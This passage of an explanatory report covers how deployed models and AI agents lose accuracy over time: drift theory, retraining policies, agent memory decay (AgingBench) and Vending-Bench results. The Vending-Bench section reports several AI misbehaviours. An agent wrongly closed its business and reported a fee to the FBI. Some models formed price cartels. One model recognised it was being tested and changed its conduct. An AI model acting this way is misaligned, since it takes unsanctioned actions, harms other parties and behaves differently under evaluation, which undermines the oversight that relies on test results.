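Changes in a hosted model's answers are much weaker evidence of ageing. Guan and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 answered questions from a radiology examination twice, several months apart, and gave a different answer 25.5% of the time. But some changes may have replaced wrong answers with right ones, and the same model can give different answers even on the same day. The provider may also have changed the model between the two runs, in which case the experiment did not test an unchanged model. Guan and colleagues suggest this possibility when they link such drift to updates that improve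 one ability but weaken another.

If a system can look up current information, its answers depend less on what the model learned in training. The invoice agent reads bank details from the company's records, so a supplier's new account number causes no error if the records have been updated and the agent checks them. An agent that keeps its own notes can also lose accuracy as those notes become outdated.

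### The invoice agent after a year

Ben-David and colleagues proved a simpler limit that suits the invoice agent better because it does not involve a class of models. The error on new cases is at most the sum of the error on old cases, a distance between the two sets of inputs, and the share of cases whose right answer has changed. If the mix of invoices stays the same, the distance is zero, and the agent can lose accuracy only on invoices that now need a different answer.

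If at most 0.01% of the right answers change each day, at most 3.65% will have changed after 365 days. The agent's success rate could then fall from 98% to as low as 94.35%, and wrong payments could rise from 20 a day to about 56. If the changes come at a steady rate, sustained reliability over the year is at least about 96.2%. The 0.01% rate is a tenth of the daily loss in the earlier example with retraining every 20 days.

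The full loss occurs only if every change affects an invoice the agent would otherwise have paid correctly, and no answer changes back. The limit excludes sudden changes, which could reduce accuracy much more. If a new tax rule changed the right answer for 30% of invoices in one day, the agent could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. Redesigned invoices could cause more errors by changing the mix of inputs.

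The company can't learn the rate of change from the incoming invoices alone, since they may look the same as before. A clerk would have to work out the right payment for a sample and compare it with what the old rules would give. After 30 days at 0.01% a day, only 0.3% of the correct payments would have changed, or about three in a sample of 1,000. About one such sample in twenty would contain none of them by chance. If the company knows the rate from experience, it can set a deadline for maintenance. To keep the loss below one percentage point at this rate, someone has to update the agent within 100 days, and the update has to restore the lost accuracy.

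## The error that remains when the model is kept up to date

Updating a model restores its accuracy only if the new training data match current conditions. Training data come from the past, so some of their answers may already be out of date. A company can limit this by using only the most recent cases, but the model then has fewer examples to learn from. As long as the world keeps changing, even a model that learns from every new case will therefore keep making some errors.

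### How far back to look

Suppose a model learns a yes-or-no rule from the last m cases and their right answers. If the correct rule never changed, the model's error rate would be about d/m, where d measures the complexity of the rules it could learn. The standard measure is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases to which those rules can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. For example, d is 1 if the model learns a single limit below which to approve invoices, and 10 if it learns a separate limit for each of ten suppliers.

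If the rule does change, let the *drift rate* D be the probability that the right answer to a random case changes between one case and the next. The average case in the window is m/2 cases old, so about mD/2 of the answers have changed since. Adding the two sources of error gives

error ≈ d/m + mD/2.

A longer window makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Their sum is lowest when the two terms are equal, at m = √(2d/D), and the error is then √(2dD).

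In the invoice example, 0.01% of the right answers change each day, so at 1,000 invoices a day, D is one in 10 million per invoice. With d at 10, the best window is about 14,100 invoices, or two weeks, and the error floor is 0.14%. A window of three days would give an error of 0.35% because it holds too few examples, and a window of 100 days would give 0.51% because too many of its examples are out of date. If the right answers changed a hundred times as fast, the best window would fall to about 1,400 invoices and the floor would rise tenfold, to 1.4%.

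These figures show how the floor scales, but they do not predict its exact level, because the derivation sets unknown constants to one. They also depend on d, and a value of 10 assumes that the agent has to relearn only a simple rule, such as ten payment limits. For a neural network with a d of 10 million, the formula would give an error of 141%, which is not useful to the company.

### Why no learning method can remove the floor

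David Helmbold and Philip Long proved in 1994 that, for some common classes of model, no method can do much better than a simple window. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) gives the result with its constants.

The proof uses a line divided into n equal segments, each with one movable boundary. Cases to the left of the boundary in their segment are a yes, and the rest are a no. Ten suppliers, each with a payment limit that creeps up or down, would be an example with n at 10. If the drift rate is at least e⁴ε²/n, then for any algorithm and any moment there is some pattern of drift that pushes the error above ε. (The result covers values of ε up to 1/e², or about 14%.)

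Solving for ε gives a floor of √(nD)/e². With n = 10 and the invoice agent's drift rate, the floor is 0.0135%, about a tenth of the 0.14% from the simple formula. The company would make roughly one wrong payment a week from drift alone, whatever learning method it used.

An algorithm can detect that a boundary has moved only when a case falls between the old position and the new one. Such cases are rare when the drift is slow, and the boundaries move again before enough of them arrive to locate every boundary.

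The limit also applies to the many familiar classes of model that contain this arrangement of boundaries, such as linear separators, which divide the cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. In 1999 Long described an algorithm whose error is of the order √(dD) for any class with a finite d. The lowest achievable error for linear separators and similar classes is therefore known up to a constant factor. A simple window does almost as well, with an extra factor that grows only with the square root of log(1/D).

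Running the system for longer does not eliminate the errors either if drift continues at a constant rate. For lines through the centre of a circle, Hanneke and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee that its average error rate will fall to zero unless the average drift rate does too. In their proof, a coin toss before each case decides whether the line turns slightly. No algorithm can know the result in advance, so it has to guess on the cases that the turn would affect.

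### What the proofs assume

These theorems assume that cases are independent and always come from the same distribution, that some model in the class is exactly right at every moment, and that the right answer arrives straight after each prediction. They also describe the worst pattern of drift at a given rate, and real changes can be easier to follow. If a supplier raises its prices by 2% every January, a model could learn the pattern and anticipate the next rise. When the government announces a new tax rate, someone can enter it in the system before it takes effect. The floor applies to changes that the system has to infer from its cases.

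Unreliable answers raise the floor. If clerks sometimes record the wrong answer, or the inputs don't fully determine it, a case that contradicts the model may be noise rather than a sign of change. The model then needs far more examples, and the term d/m becomes √(d/m). *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) reports that the floor in this setting is on the order of (dD)^(1/3) and that this cannot be improved.

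For the invoice agent, (dD)^(1/3) is 1%, and the best window is about 100,000 invoices instead of 14,100. The 1% is added to the errors that the best model in the class would make. The cube root makes the floor less sensitive to the speed of change, so drift a hundred times as fast would multiply it by 4.6 instead of 10.

Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm chooses a window without needing the drift rate, which companies rarely know. It starts from the latest case and keeps doubling the window, each time comparing the recent half of the data with the whole. If some model's measured error differs between the two by more than chance would explain, the rule has probably changed, and the algorithm keeps the shorter window. Its guaranteed error is within a constant factor of what it could guarantee if the drift were known in advance. Hanneke and colleagues instead use the longest stretch of history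 that a single model can fit with only a few mistakes. Both methods search the whole class of models, which can be impractical for large neural networks.

More data from the same period cannot replace newer data. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift*, Peng, Zhang and Tang (2025) derived an upper bound on the long-run error of a model that many devices train together without pooling their data. Part of the bound shrinks towards zero as the devices collect more examples, but the rest depends on how far apart successive data distributions are and does not shrink. An upper bound cannot prove that the error persists, but this one is consistent with Helmbold and Long's lower bound.

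### Few correct answers, and late ones

After release, nobody works out the right answer for most cases. Suppose a clerk checks a random 5% of the invoices. A window of m invoices then contains only 0.05m usable examples, so the first term of the formula becomes d/(0.05m). The best window grows to about 63,000 invoices, or nine weeks, and the floor rises to 0.63%. In general, having right answers for a share f of the cases multiplies the floor by 1/√f, so checking four times as many invoices would halve the floor.

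A delay in receiving the right answers adds a separate loss. If they arrive 30 days late, every example is 30,000 invoices older. At one change in 10 million per invoice, that adds 0.3 percentage points to the error. The delay doesn't change the best window, because no window can make the examples arrive sooner.

| Right answers available | Best window | Error floor | Wrong payments a day |
|---|---|---|---|
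| All invoices, at once | 14,100 invoices | 0.14% | 1.4 |
| 5% of invoices, at once | 63,200 invoices | 0.63% | 6.3 |
| 5% of invoices, 30 days late | 63,200 invoices | 0.93% | 9.3 |

Scarce and late answers therefore raise the error floor from 0.14% to 0.93%, nearly seven times as high, even though the model and the rate of drift stay the same. An agent that nobody updates would take about three months to lose that much accuracy.

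The company could save labour by choosing which invoices to check. Hanneke and colleagues describe an algorithm for linear separators that obtains the correct answer only for cases close to its current boundary, where a small shift in the boundary could change the classification. The share of cases checked is of the order √(dD) × log^(3/2)(1/(dD)), or about 5% for the invoice example with constants set to one. The error stays close to the level achievable by checking every case, whereas checking a random 5% multiplies the error floor by 4.5. The proof requires cases to be spread evenly over a sphere, which real invoices are not. An agent that checks only doubtful cases would also miss a rule change that affects cases it classes as clear.

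Customer complaints are an even less balanced source of answers. An underpaid supplier will usually complain, but an overpaid one may not. A model that learns mainly from complaints could correct its underpayments and go on overpaying.

### When predictions change what they predict

In the theorems, drift does not depend on the model, but people often react to a model's predictions. Suppose a clinic displays a forecast of the waiting time, and some patients leave when the forecast is long. If the actual wait in minutes is 60 minus half the forecast, a forecast of 50 leads to a wait of 35. Retraining on that result gives a forecast of 35 and a wait of 42.5. The next retraining gives a forecast of 42.5 and a wait of 38.75, and so on until both settle at 40.

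If patients react more strongly, the forecasts may never settle. If the wait were 88 minutes minus 1.2 times the forecast, a forecast of 40 minutes would again produce a wait of 40, but a forecast of 50 would produce a wait of 28. After retraining, the forecast would be 28 and the wait 54. After another retraining, the forecast would be 54 and the wait 23. Each retraining moves the forecast further from 40, and retraining more often would only make the swings faster.

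Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this effect *performative prediction* in 2020 and worked out when retraining settles. Let ε be the maximum shift in the data per unit of change in the model, β how strongly such a shift changes the slope of the training loss, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the settling point by at most εβ/γ. In the clinic example with squared error, γ equals β, so retraining settles if ε is below 1. The proof requires a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks generally don't have.

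A model that has stopped changing with retraining is the best one for the data it produces, but it may not be the best overall. A different model might lead people to behave in ways that are easier to predict. Retraining would not find that model, because each round treats people's latest behaviour as fixed.

AI systems can also reduce the supply of right answers. Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, cite a 25% drop in posts on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions, within months of ChatGPT's release. Language models learn from such forums, so when people ask a model instead, later models have less new material to learn from. By the formula above, halving the fresh answers would raise the floor by about 41%. This figure assumes that the remaining answers are a random sample, but Fono and colleagues cite evidence that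 the questions people still post have become harder.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Retraining can also make a model worse at tasks it has already learned. Training a neural network only on new examples changes the same internal weights that store its earlier learning, and may erase that learning. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to a number, then soon got those sums wrong when it was trained to add two.

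A short training window causes similar losses even if the model is retrained from scratch each time. The best window for tracking the invoice agent's changing rules was two weeks, but a two-week window will usually contain no example of an invoice that arrives once a year. Adding older cases to the training data restores such examples, but it also brings back outdated answers to common cases.

Keeping several old models is another way to preserve knowledge. *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions* (2023) compared ways of maintaining models that predict failures in computer systems. On data from the storage company Backblaze, a decision tree that was never retrained had an AUC of 0.77. Retraining, either regularly or after a drift alarm, raised it to 0.83. A weighted group of models from different periods reached 0.86.

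Repeated training can also make a network less able to learn anything new, an effect known as *loss of plasticity*. In 2023 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. Regularly resetting a few little-used parts of the network largely prevented the decline.

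A company that retrains every month would need more than 160 years to reach 2,000 updates, and its data would change less abruptly between updates. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a business system would lose much in practice. Training from scratch avoids the problem, but it is too expensive for most users of large language models.

### Retraining on a schedule

With periodic retraining, accuracy rises after each update and then falls again. Fono and colleagues recorded this pattern over 52 weeks in a model that predicted which questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, would attract many views. A version trained only once fell from an AUC of about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. A version retrained every 13 weeks on all the data so far mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70, rising briefly to about 0.80 at each retraining. Testing this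 version only after each update would have overstated its usual AUC by about 0.10 to 0.15.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared scheduled model updates with updates triggered by changes in the data in their preprint *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*. They used 1.35 million loans to test models that predict default. All versions started with loans issued before 2010 and were then tested on loans from 2010 to 2018. One policy retrained the model every year on the previous three years of loans. Another retrained or recalibrated it only when the data had changed by more than a set amount. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities but leaves the ranking of borrowers essentially unchanged.

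| Policy | Updates over nine years | Average AUC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | None | 0.608 | 3.5% |
| Yearly recalibration | 9 recalibrations | 0.608 | 2.6% |
| Updates after drift | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 0.641 | 3.2% |
| Yearly retraining | 9 retrainings | 0.661 | 2.5% |

The drift-triggered policy achieved about 62% of the gain in AUC from yearly retraining, with one retraining instead of nine. This result is probably too favourable, because Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds using the same nine years they tested the policy on. A real lender would have had to set them in advance.

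The preprint reports that its drift-triggered policy cost 12 units against 45 for yearly retraining, a saving of 73%. That figure depends on the preprint's own cost settings of five units for a retraining and one for a recalibration. The policy's one retraining and two recalibrations should cost only seven units, so the total may include the initial training. The preprint's main claim is that selective updates make performance steadier from year to year, but the 95% intervals for that measure overlap almost completely.

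### Why drift alarms often disappoint

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026), a single-author preprint based on 3,933 simulated runs, found that using alarms to decide when to retrain often wasted the limited opportunities to do so. Alarms seem more efficient than a schedule because they should trigger retraining only when it is needed. In the main experiment, each stream had 10,000 artificial cases, and the rule began to change halfway through. Each policy could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives accuracy after the change began, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

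| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when errors exceed a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when a statistical test detects drift | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Random runs of mistakes often set off the error threshold, which used between 66% and 77% of its retrainings before the rule had changed. The statistical test, which compared older and newer error rates, rarely detected gradual change because the difference between neighbouring periods was too small. The alarms beat the schedule only when the rule switched back and forth, and that advantage could have been chance.

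Slow retraining also caused problems because the simulation allowed only one retraining at a time. If each took 520 cases and the schedule called for one every 500, every other retraining was skipped. But the same delay improved the error-threshold policy under sudden change, from 49.3% to 71.7%, because it kept the policy from using all its allowed retrainings on false alarms.

Dasari's results are compatible with those of Rahman and Tabassum. In both studies, regular retraining gave the best average predictions when change was not recurring. The alarm looked better in Rahman and Tabassum's study because they counted the retrainings it saved, whereas Dasari gave every policy the same allowance of retrainings and no credit for unused ones. An alarm doesn't always save many retrainings. On one set of disk data, *McUDI* (2024) reports an alarm that triggered an average of 23.5 retrainings out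 of a possible 25, with about the same AUC as a fixed schedule.

Many alarms monitor a model's inputs because the correct answers arrive late. In *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, a single-author preprint, Shikhman (2026) tested an alarm that triggers retraining based on an estimate of how far the inputs have moved since the last retraining. For traffic to a Wikipedia page, this method slightly outperformed daily retraining with 2.7% as many updates. For heartbeats, it performed worse than retraining at every step, with an average loss of 0.322 compared with 0.129. Shikhman attributes this failure to changes in how the signals relate to the diagnosis, which an input alarm can miss. The preprint also reports that the two approaches performed similarly on share prices, but both losses were above 0.693, the loss from always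 predicting 50%, so neither model was useful.

Operators can also respond to drift by changing how the system uses its scores, which takes fewer resources than retraining the model. In simulated streams, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that when drift made the model worse, a monitoring loop reacted too late and too little. The policies that did best in those cases moved only the decision threshold, without retraining the model.

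### When updates make little difference

Some models barely need retraining. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) compared a risk model trained once with one retrained before each of five test periods. Both averaged an F1 score of 0.87, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real cases found. The fixed model's score fell slightly in the last two periods, so the result might not hold over a longer period.

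In other cases retraining appears to fail because the task has become harder. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors over four periods. The fixed model's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, while the best score among the retrained models fell from 0.30 to 0.22. One model, trained on data from the third period, had the best score in both the first period and the last. Stale training data can't easily explain why that model did worse on later cases than on much earlier ones. The later frauds were probably harder to detect, which a different retraining schedule would not have changed.

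Updating after every case can make scheduled retraining unnecessary. When Dasari's models learned from each case as soon as its answer arrived, they reached about 77% accuracy after the change, and further retraining added nothing of practical importance in any of 54 comparisons. These were simple linear models, and Dasari did not test late answers, which are common in lending and fraud detection.

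Other models can do very badly with case-by-case updates. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) compared these updates with retraining on a fixed number of cases collected after a change. On motion-capture data, a neural network had an average squared error of 413 with case-by-case updates and 9.9 after retraining on 128 new cases. Using the data to choose the number of cases reduced the error to 7.1. The best fixed number was 128 for a kernel method and 2,048 for a group of decision trees, so a company can't rely on the same number for every system.

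For the invoice agent, the 0.93% floor assumes an update after every case. Retraining every 20 days would add 0.1 percentage points on average, and retraining every 90 days would add 0.45. It would be hard to improve on these schedules by retraining in response to an alarm. If the clerk checks 50 invoices a day, 20 days of checks should find about 20 errors if the error rate is still 2% and 30 if it has risen to 3%. An alarm set at 29 errors would go off by chance in about one 20-day period in 30 when the rate hasn't changed, and would still miss a rise to 3% about 40% of the time. With answers arriving 30 days late, even a correct alarm would come a month after the errors it counted.

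## How an agent's stored memory degrades over many sessions

So far the invoice agent has started fresh with each invoice. Suppose the company now lets it keep notes from one day to the next, such as which manager approves which supplier's bills. The model's weights stay the same, but the agent's answers now depend on notes that grow and change every day.

Chen and colleagues distinguish this kind of memory from the *context window*, the amount of text a model can read at once. An agent with a very long context window still has no long-term memory if every session starts with nothing from earlier ones.

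### Four stages and four kinds of decline

Zhu and colleagues divide an agent's memory into four stages. The system writes part of each session into memory, stores it, retrieves some of it when someone asks a question, and uses that text to answer. It has to select what to keep before it receives any later questions. *AgingBench*, the benchmark they published in May 2026 and later revised, measures four ways this process goes wrong.

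*Compression* loses details when a system shortens its history. In one test, a user mentioned in session 4 that she was loyal to a cosmetics brand, VelvetEssence. GPT-6 Luna rewrote its summary after every session, and by session 30 the line about the brand had moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. The summary then outgrew its word limit and the software cut off the end, so by session 35 it no longer mentioned the brand.

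*Interference* can cause errors even when nothing is missing from memory. In one example, a user's budget app worked with ZephyrBank, and an app belonging to someone called Alex worked with StarlingBank. A system that had stored every exchange retrieved both bank names, but not the sentence that said the StarlingBank app was Alex's. It told the user that her bank was StarlingBank.

*Revision* errors occur when a value changes and the agent gives an old value. In one history, a user changed coworking spaces dozens of times, so the agent had to pick the latest name from a long list of similar statements.

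*Maintenance* errors follow from an operation on the agent itself, such as replacing the model that writes its memory.

### How much the agents lost

The preprint reports over 400 runs with six models, ten memory systems and six kinds of assistant, including a research assistant and a travel planner. The main experiments lasted 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens. A program inserted facts in the first eight sessions and similar facts about other people later. It then gave the agent the same questions at intervals and used fixed rules, rather than a language model, to check the answers against a key.

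The table shows accuracy on facts that never changed, at session 8 and at session 50.

| What the model reads | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| Search results from the full history | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
| A notebook the model edits itself | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
| The latest session and a summary of the rest | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

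Newer models nearly eliminated the decline when they read everything or kept their own notes. They made little difference when the agent relied on search, because even a better model can't use a passage that the search didn't return. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model fixes only the stages it performs itself.

The summaries did badly partly because the experiment capped their length at about 2% of the text they replaced, while the notebook had no such limit. The 50-session histories also contained as much competing material as the 200-session ones, so agents in ordinary use would probably decline more slowly per session.

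No system did best on everything. With GPT-6 Luna, the summary system gave an outdated value for 4% of the facts that had changed, but it lost 97% of the facts that hadn't. Search over the full history lost nothing, but it gave an outdated value 54% of the time.

All these scores come from direct questions, such as "Who is my current nutritionist?" Accuracy was lower when users asked for an e-mail to "my current nutritionist" and left the agent to look up the name. Most failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail. Scores on direct questions therefore probably overstate how reliable an agent's memory is in practical tasks.

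### What happens when the model changes

To test maintenance, the researchers replaced the memory-writing model at session 30 and left the question-answering model unchanged. They compared each run with an otherwise identical one without the replacement. Systems that store raw exchanges or extracted facts lost at most 3% more of their facts in the runs with the replacement.

Replacing the model had less predictable effects on memories that a model keeps rewriting. When GPT-4o mini took over a notebook from GPT-6 Luna, the notebook lost an extra 18% of its facts, while the opposite change saved 21%. The largest loss came from upgrading the summary system from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Haiku 5.5, after which an extra 64% of the stored facts disappeared. The newer model was worse at maintaining the summary. In runs without a replacement, it had lost 88% of the facts by session 50, compared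 with 30% for the older model.

Of the 12 model replacements in memories of this kind, five increased the loss of facts, six reduced it and one made no difference, and several of the changes were small enough to be chance. The preprint's summary of these results, that replacing the model makes such a memory lose facts, is therefore too broad. A company can't tell from a model's general ability which result it will get, so it would have to try the new model on a copy of its existing memory first.

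### Finding the stage that failed

To find which stage caused a wrong answer, Zhu and colleagues repeat each question with parts of the memory system replaced by an *oracle*, a program that is given the location of the answer. In one test, the oracle replaces the search and gives the model the relevant items from the agent's own store. In another, it gives the model the relevant passages of the original conversations. Both include the competing facts, unmarked, so the model still has to tell them apart.

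Suppose an agent answers 60% of questions correctly using the stored items it retrieves itself, 85% when given the right stored items, and 98% when given the original passages. Retrieval accounts for 25 percentage points of error and writing to memory for 13. The remaining two points are errors of use, where the model had the evidence and still answered wrongly. When the whole memory fits in the prompt, there is no search, so the researchers check whether the answer is present in the text.

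These tests used the question about the budget app, which six of the seven systems had wrongly answered with StarlingBank. Three of the six answered correctly once they were given the right items from their own store, so they needed a better search. The other three needed the original conversations to answer correctly. One of those three, Mem0, had stored the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was. The seventh system, the notebook, had recorded who owned each app and answered correctly.

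Given only the relevant passages, GPT-6 Luna made errors in using them in at most 3% of cases. When the researchers mixed the same passages into the text each agent would normally have read at session 50, the error rate rose to 20% for Mem0 and 14% for the summary system, but stayed at 2% for search over raw conversations.

### A year of running a vending machine

An agent that acts on a false memory can also make its situation worse. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The models ordered stock by e-mail, set prices and could keep notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one person who tried once, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

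When a run failed, the cause was usually a trivial mistake. For example, an agent took the expected delivery date as proof that the goods had arrived, tried to stock the machine that morning and got an error message. It only needed to check again later, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

Running out of context space did not cause these breakdowns. Each model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens, although all of them could read at least 100,000. Backlund and Petersson report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled its 30,000 tokens after 51 days on average, while its sales stopped after 102. Across nine models, the correlation between when the tokens filled up and when sales stopped was only 0.17.

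That correlation is weak evidence, because it depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Among the other eight models it is about 0.81, perhaps only because some let more days pass per message and so reach both dates later. A failure long after the memory fills up doesn't rule out forgetting, because old messages start to drop out once the memory is full. Still, the results suggest that a growing text can't be the whole explanation.

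Newer models do much better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of its original benchmark, covers a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, so the best model makes roughly a quarter of that.

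A newer model doesn't always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), less than Claude Opus 5, though the gap is smaller than the $2,094 margin reported for Opus 5. Claude Opus 4.8 also performed worse than its predecessor, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), but it formed price cartels less often than earlier models.

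Money is therefore only a rough measure of how well an agent keeps track of its business. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a finding by Andon Labs that Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th, recognised the test, suspected that its suppliers were fake and placed only small orders. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a final balance also shows little about why an agent did well or badly. The benchmark tracks performance over time and across several sites, and it lists other simulations of a supermarket and groups of online stores.

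### Remedies and their costs

Rereading the original records works best for simple facts. GPT-6 Sol answered 99% of AgingBench's questions correctly when it read the whole history each time. But each answer requires reading about 122,000 tokens after 50 sessions and 444,000 after 200. With one question per session, the total is about 3 million tokens over 50 sessions and 44 million over 200, or about 15 times as much reading for four times as many sessions.

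If every note includes its owner, its date and a link to the original conversation, the agent only has to reread one passage instead of the whole history. This should prevent errors like Mem0's, although Zhu and colleagues did not test it on its own. The search still has to find the right note, which was the weak point of the systems that kept everything.

Values that change often may not belong in free text. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing them in a structured record that the system updates with each change, but someone has to decide in advance which values to track. The invoice agent already works this way for bank details, which it reads from the company's records.

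Resetting an agent's memory removes both clutter and false beliefs. A vending agent that had wrongly closed its business might have recovered if it had restarted with only the current stock list. A reset also deletes every fact stored only in the memory, so it suits agents whose important facts are also recorded elsewhere.

A more expensive memory system isn't necessarily better. Processing 18 histories with GPT-6 Luna cost at least $3.30 using the notebook and $18 using A-Mem, a more elaborate system. A-Mem gave outdated values for 74% of the facts that had changed, compared with 6% for the notebook.

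### Whether the decline levels off

The 200-session experiments mainly tested search and reading the full history, both with GPT-6 Luna. The table shows accuracy at session 200 for values that had changed different numbers of times.

| Versions so far | Search: current value | Search: previous value | Search: number of versions | Full history: current value | Full history: number of versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
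| 6 | 97% | 93% | 69% | 94% | 92% |
| 10 | 96% | 82% | 46% | 97% | 61% |
| 20 | 53% | 21% | 0% | 94% | 17% |
| 30 | 32% | 8% | 0% | 83% | 6% |

Accuracy stayed between 96% and 100% for comparable values that had never changed, so age alone did little harm over 200 sessions. The damage came from the number of competing versions of a value.

The search results are close to what random selection would produce. In the published example, a search returns ten passages. If it picks them at random from V similar versions, the chance that the current one is among them is 10/V, which is 50% for 20 versions and 33% for 30. To name the previous value, the agent needs the last two versions, and the chance of finding both is 24% for 20 versions and 10% for 30. All four figures are within three percentage points of the measurements. If this explanation is right, search accuracy will keep falling towards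 zero as a value continues to change.

The data don't show whether other kinds of memory keep degrading or level off. The summary system had already lost almost everything by session 50. GPT-6 Luna's notebook fell only from 90% to 87% over 50 sessions, which could be the start of a slow decline or a level it can hold. In the 200-session experiments, Zhu and colleagues report that notebook memory held up as the number of versions of a value grew, while search did not. That result covers values the user kept updating, so it doesn't show whether a notebook would slowly lose facts that come up only once.

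An agent's overall accuracy can level off even if it eventually loses every note, because people mostly ask about recent matters. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 daily invoices depend on a note, and the agent loses 2% of its remaining notes each day. If the notes it needs are ten days old on average, with older ones steadily rarer, about 83% of them will still be there, however long the agent runs. If every missing note leads to a wrong payment, that adds about eight wrong payments a day to the original 20. But a note about a supplier that sends one invoice a year would almost certainly be gone when the next invoice arrived.

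## Cases nobody planned for

However carefully a company trains and tests its agent, some invoices that arrive after release will be unlike any the company has received. An agent that has lost its note about a once-a-year supplier is in a different position, because it has dealt with that supplier before.

The term "edge case" covers several situations that need different remedies. Some cases are rare but of a known kind, such as a credit note in Norwegian kroner when the training data contain only two such notes. More examples will usually help with these. Other cases are of a kind absent from the data, such as the first letter from an administrator collecting debts owed to a bankrupt supplier. The agent then has to work out what to do from its knowledge of other cases.

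In other cases the instructions don't cover the situation or are wrong for it. Suppose an agent is instructed to pay every invoice that matches a purchase order, and then two suppliers merge and both bill for the same delivery. If the agent follows its instructions, it pays twice. More data would not fix this, because someone at the company first has to decide what the agent should do.

### The chance that the next case is new

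*Missing mass* is the probability that the next case is of a kind not seen so far. Dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of cases seen gives a good estimate of it, called the *Good–Turing estimate*. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking.

Suppose the company sorts 10,000 invoices by kind and finds 60 kinds with a single invoice each. If a clerk takes one invoice from the pile at random, there is a 60 in 10,000 chance that the rest of the pile contains no other invoice of its kind. The next invoice to arrive is in almost the same position, so there is about a 0.6% chance that the pile contains no invoice of its kind.

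If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all cases, the expected number of kinds seen once in n cases, divided by n, is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1) over all kinds. This sum is also the expected missing mass after n − 1 cases. The estimate's standard error is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. If 20 kinds appeared twice, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, and the missing mass is probably between 0.4% and 0.8%.

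If the agent fails on half of the new kinds of invoice, it gets 0.3% of all invoices wrong, or three a day. These errors are in addition to the 20 wrong payments on the first day if that day brought only familiar kinds. Otherwise, the 20 already include some errors on new kinds.

### How the tail sets the pace of improvement

The missing mass shrinks as the company sees more invoices, but how quickly depends on how common the rare kinds are. If there were 1,000 equally common kinds, the chance that the next invoice is a new kind would be 37% after 1,000 invoices and less than 0.01% after 10,000. In practice, a few kinds usually account for most invoices, and many other kinds are rare.

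Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common kind of invoice is proportional to 1/k². The most common kind makes up 61% of invoices, the tenth 0.6% and the hundredth 0.006%. After n invoices, the company will probably have seen most kinds that are more common than one in n. There are roughly √n such kinds, and the rest together make up roughly 1/√n of invoices. A more exact calculation gives a missing mass of 0.69/√n.

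| Invoices seen | Time at 1,000 a day | Missing mass | Wrong payments a day if half fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 days | 0.69% | 3.5 |
| 1 million | 2.7 years | 0.069% | 0.35 |
| 100 million | 274 years | 0.0069% | 0.035 |

Each tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as much data. It would take a thousand times as much with a heavier tail, where frequencies fall as 1/k^1.5, and about 32 times as much with a lighter one, where they fall as 1/k³. An agent can therefore improve quickly in its first weeks and then seem to stop, even though it still learns from every new kind of case it encounters.

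Sharing data shortens the wait. A software firm that runs the same agent for 100 similar companies would see a million invoices in ten days. But each company also brings its own kinds of invoices, so the gain is less than proportional to the number of invoices.

### When the estimate fails

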